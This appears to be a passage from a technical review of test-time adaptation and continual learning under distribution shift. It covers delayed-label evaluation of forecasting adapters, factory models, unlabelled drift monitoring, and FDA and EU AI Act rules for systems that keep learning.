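When a model predicts the next $H = 24$ hours of electricity demand, the complete label exists only 24 hours later, and a metering company may need longer to verify it. Some earlier tests let the model train on all 24 values after one hour, when 23 of them had not happened yet. Fentazi and colleagues give the model the label of a forecast made at step $s$ only at step $s + d$, with $d \ge H$. On ETTh2, a set of hourly transformer readings, a simple running correction had a squared error 83% or 110% higher with properly delayed labels than with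 early ones, depending on the forecaster.

They ran four published methods, TAFAS, COSA, PETSA and DynaTTA, from their released code, and added two simple correctors that leave the forecaster unchanged. RLS-Bank fits small linear corrections by recursive least squares, a textbook method that needs no learning rate. It runs six versions with different memory lengths and takes the median of their forecasts and the uncorrected forecast. ELF-mix trains a separate linear forecaster on recent data and blends its forecast with the frozen model's, giving more weight to whichever has had the lower error.

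The table gives squared errors at the shortest permissible delay, on data scaled to a common unit:

| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | – |
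| RLS-Bank | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |
| ELF-mix | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | – | – |

Adaptation clearly works on ETTm1, where DynaTTA cut the error by 60%. On the other four datasets, the largest statistically significant improvement by any published method was TAFAS's 0.5% on Traffic, and TAFAS made those forecasts slightly worse when labels arrived later. All four published methods made the Electricity forecasts significantly worse. Even on ETTm1, ELF-mix beat DynaTTA, and RLS-Bank nearly matched it with about 1/2,500 of the computation per update.

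Smaller updates also worked better when labels arrived later. As the delay grew, the best learning rate for Fentazi and colleagues' own gradient-trained adapters fell, and the best memory length for recursive least squares increased. To see why, suppose a forecaster's bias varies around zero, with a correlation of 0.97 between one hour and the next. After 24 hours the correlation is 0.48, so the best correction is about half of the observed bias. After 96 hours it is 0.05, so the old error is nearly useless and correcting for all of it adds new error. On ETTh2, COSA's error rose from 1.73 to 2.13 when the delay went from 24 to 96 steps. RLS-Bank also became harmful there. ELF-mix did not, because it returned to the frozen model's forecasts as its own got worse.

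An operator can tune a learning rate only for a delay that is known and stable. The operator also needs a way to find the best value, and Fentazi and colleagues chose theirs in hindsight. In every case they tried, between three and eleven of the twelve gradient settings diverged.

The training recipe changed the error even more than adaptation did. Without adaptation, the same PatchTST network on the same data split had an error of 119.6 on Electricity when trained with Fentazi and colleagues' recipe and 4.76 with the recipe from the published code, a factor of 25. On ETTh2 the factor was 5. On ETTm1 the published recipe was worse, with an error of 1.52 compared with 1.14.

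On Electricity, RLS-Bank reduced a badly trained model's error from 119.6 to 5.7, a factor of 21. So adaptation can repair most of the damage from bad training. But the repaired model was still worse than the well-trained one with no adaptation, and hardly better than repeating the value from the same time a day earlier, which gave 6.5. A large gain from adaptation may therefore mean only that the source model was poor. On ETTm1, PatchTST was better than the simpler DLinear when both were frozen, but worse once both used RLS-Bank.

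### Factories that can obtain new labels

Manufacturers face similar drift as tools wear and products change, but they can often measure the true outcome. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) concerns models that predict a silicon wafer's measurements during production. Its method leaves the main model unchanged and learns two corrections from the observed errors. The first learns any relationship between the errors and a particular sensor reading. Its weights start at zero, so it doesn't change the predictions until it has learned from observed errors. The second takes effect when a shift exceeds a set threshold.

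Labels don't prevent forgetting, though. A model trained on data from a plant's latest product can lose accuracy on an older one that the plant will make again next month. Sen, Goknil and colleagues (2023) kept selected old sensor data and replayed them during training. That works unless storage limits or internal rules prevent the plant from keeping the data.

In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) tested ReCL, a method that reconstructs old training examples from the model's own weights and mixes them with the new labelled data. They used public datasets and data from Bosch, including predictive maintenance (estimating from sensor data when a machine will need attention) for a high-volume machining process. They report large gains on both the public and Bosch data.

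An earlier version, by Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, explains the reconstruction. For certain networks, long training brings the weights $\theta$ close to a weighted sum of gradients on the training examples:

$$\theta \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's output and the $\lambda_i$ are the strengths of the examples. ReCL starts with random inputs $x_i$, assigns them evenly to the classes, and adjusts both the inputs and their strengths until the two sides match as closely as possible.

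The equation alone doesn't identify the data. In a linear model with one output, for example, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input, so weights of (2, 1) could come from the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths 2 and 1, or from the single input (2, 1) with strength 1. A network with many more weights than training values gives many more constraints, which makes useful reconstructions possible. The theory also assumes that training has nearly converged, and it excludes networks with common components such as bias terms and dropout.

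In source-free adaptation, companies ship the model without its source data, partly for privacy. But if someone can rebuild examples from the weights, shipping the model may still expose some of that data.

Labels also cost money, so a factory has to decide which items to inspect. Bauer, Trattnig and colleagues (2025), in *A continual active learning approach to adapt neural networks to distribution shifts*, ask a person for feedback only when a prediction seems likely to be wrong, and use the answers to update a quality-monitoring model. The saving depends on how well the method identifies likely errors, because no one inspects a defective item that the model passes with high confidence. Inspecting a few random items as well might catch some of these errors.

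### Deciding whether to adapt without labels

An operator without labels first needs to know whether the source model is still good enough. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone that encounters coasts unlike those in its training images, and argues for monitoring such systems after deployment. But it is easier to detect that inputs have changed than to tell whether predictions have become worse.

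The toy problem shows how far the two can come apart. Use the model from the entropy example, with its threshold at 0. On source data its average confidence is 84.1%, exactly its accuracy. When every input shifts up by 1.5, the results are:

| Threshold | Average confidence on the target | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (source model) | 88.3% | 65.1% |
| 1.5 (correctly adapted) | 84.1% | 84.1% |

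The source model becomes more confident because most inputs in the upper class now lie far above its threshold. An operator who estimated accuracy from confidence would conclude that accuracy had improved, and would reject the correct adaptation because it seemed to reduce accuracy.

Monitoring the inputs would detect this shift, since their average moves from 0 to 1.5. But it would also flag the earlier label-shift example, where the source model was no less accurate than before and re-centring the threshold did harm.

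Some methods estimate accuracy better, such as the one by Press and colleagues that counts changed predictions. Its estimates are typically off by about six points, so it can identify a badly failing model but can't reliably choose between two versions that differ by two or three points. Choosing learning rates and other settings without labels is difficult for the same reason.

Adaptation on demand tries to avoid unnecessary updates by waiting for a detected shift. Maharana and colleagues describe it as a middle ground between constant adaptation and a fixed model. Hybrid-TTA uses a version of this idea to decide how much to update. Its signal is the loss $L_t$ between the student's predictions and the teacher's pseudo-labels, which should jump when the scene changes because the teacher moves more slowly. It updates all the weights if

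$$L_t > \lambda_d\,\tau_t, \qquad \tau_{t+1} = 0.999\,\tau_t + 0.001\,L_t$$

where $\lambda_d$ sets the sensitivity and $\tau$ starts at zero.

Park and colleagues compared this moving threshold with the fixed threshold of an earlier detector, on street scenes with five intensities of simulated rain. The earlier detector reacted only to the heaviest rain, and then kept making full updates for a set period that ran into light rain in the next round. The moving threshold scored 66.7 mIoU and the fixed one 64.7.

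However, the moving threshold can trigger full updates even when the weather hasn't changed. It starts at zero, so it needs time to catch up even with a constant loss. If $\lambda_d$ were 1.25, for example, a constant loss would trigger full updates for about the first 1,600 images, which is one whole round of ACDC. Some of the early preference for full updates that Park and colleagues observed may therefore come from the starting value. A shift gradual enough for the teacher to follow might never raise the loss much, and the loss also stays low when student and teacher make the same mistake. By the fifth round of rain, Hybrid-TTA scored 67.4 in the lightest rain, slightly below the source model's 67.7, although it was still far ahead in the heaviest.

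Risk monitoring sets a limit on a model's error and raises an alarm when the model has probably exceeded it. The operator has to allow for repeated checks, because twenty independent daily tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, give a 64% chance of at least one. Lowering the chance to 0.25% per test keeps the overall chance below 5%, but makes real failures harder to detect. More refined methods compute bounds that stay valid however often the operator checks.

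These guarantees apply to whatever loss the monitor receives, which can be the actual error if true labels are available. A monitor that used confidence instead would have approved the source model in the table above. If true labels arrive late, they may give the error of an earlier version of the model.

Labelling even a few inputs helps if the operator chooses the right ones. Suppose the source model and an adapted copy disagree on 10% of inputs. A random sample of 100 labelled inputs estimates the difference in their accuracy with a standard error of up to 3.2 points. If the operator instead labels 100 random inputs on which the models disagree, the standard error is at most 1 point, because the other 90% of inputs can't affect the difference. The operator can use this method to choose the better model, but not to establish that either is fit for use, because it doesn't measure how often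 both make the same mistake.

All these checks assume that nobody is trying to manipulate the model. An adapting model trains on its inputs, so anyone who can supply inputs can influence its later predictions, including those for other users. Hostile inputs can cause particular errors or general failure, and a monitor that tracks confidence or averages may miss them. Limiting how far the weights can move and keeping each user's updates separate both reduce the damage. A stored copy of the source model allows recovery, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

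### Rules for systems that keep learning

Regulators approve a specific model, but a system that adapts is no longer running that model after its first update. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new authorisation for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers get some changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

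A plan may include automatic updates, and updates that differ between sites, such as tuning a model to a hospital's scanner. But the maker must be able to verify and validate the changes against acceptance criteria set beforehand. A method like Tent fits this requirement poorly because it alters the model after every batch, with no labelled test before the next patient. A maker could more easily adapt a copy on unlabelled scans, test it on a labelled set from several hospitals and release it only if it passes. Including scans from the original hospitals in that set would also test for forgetting.

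Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs to later operations. Training on pseudo-labels plausibly falls within this rule's aim, since the model's outputs become its training data. Article 43 resembles the American plans. Changes that the provider specified in advance, and that were part of the original assessment, do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

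These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.
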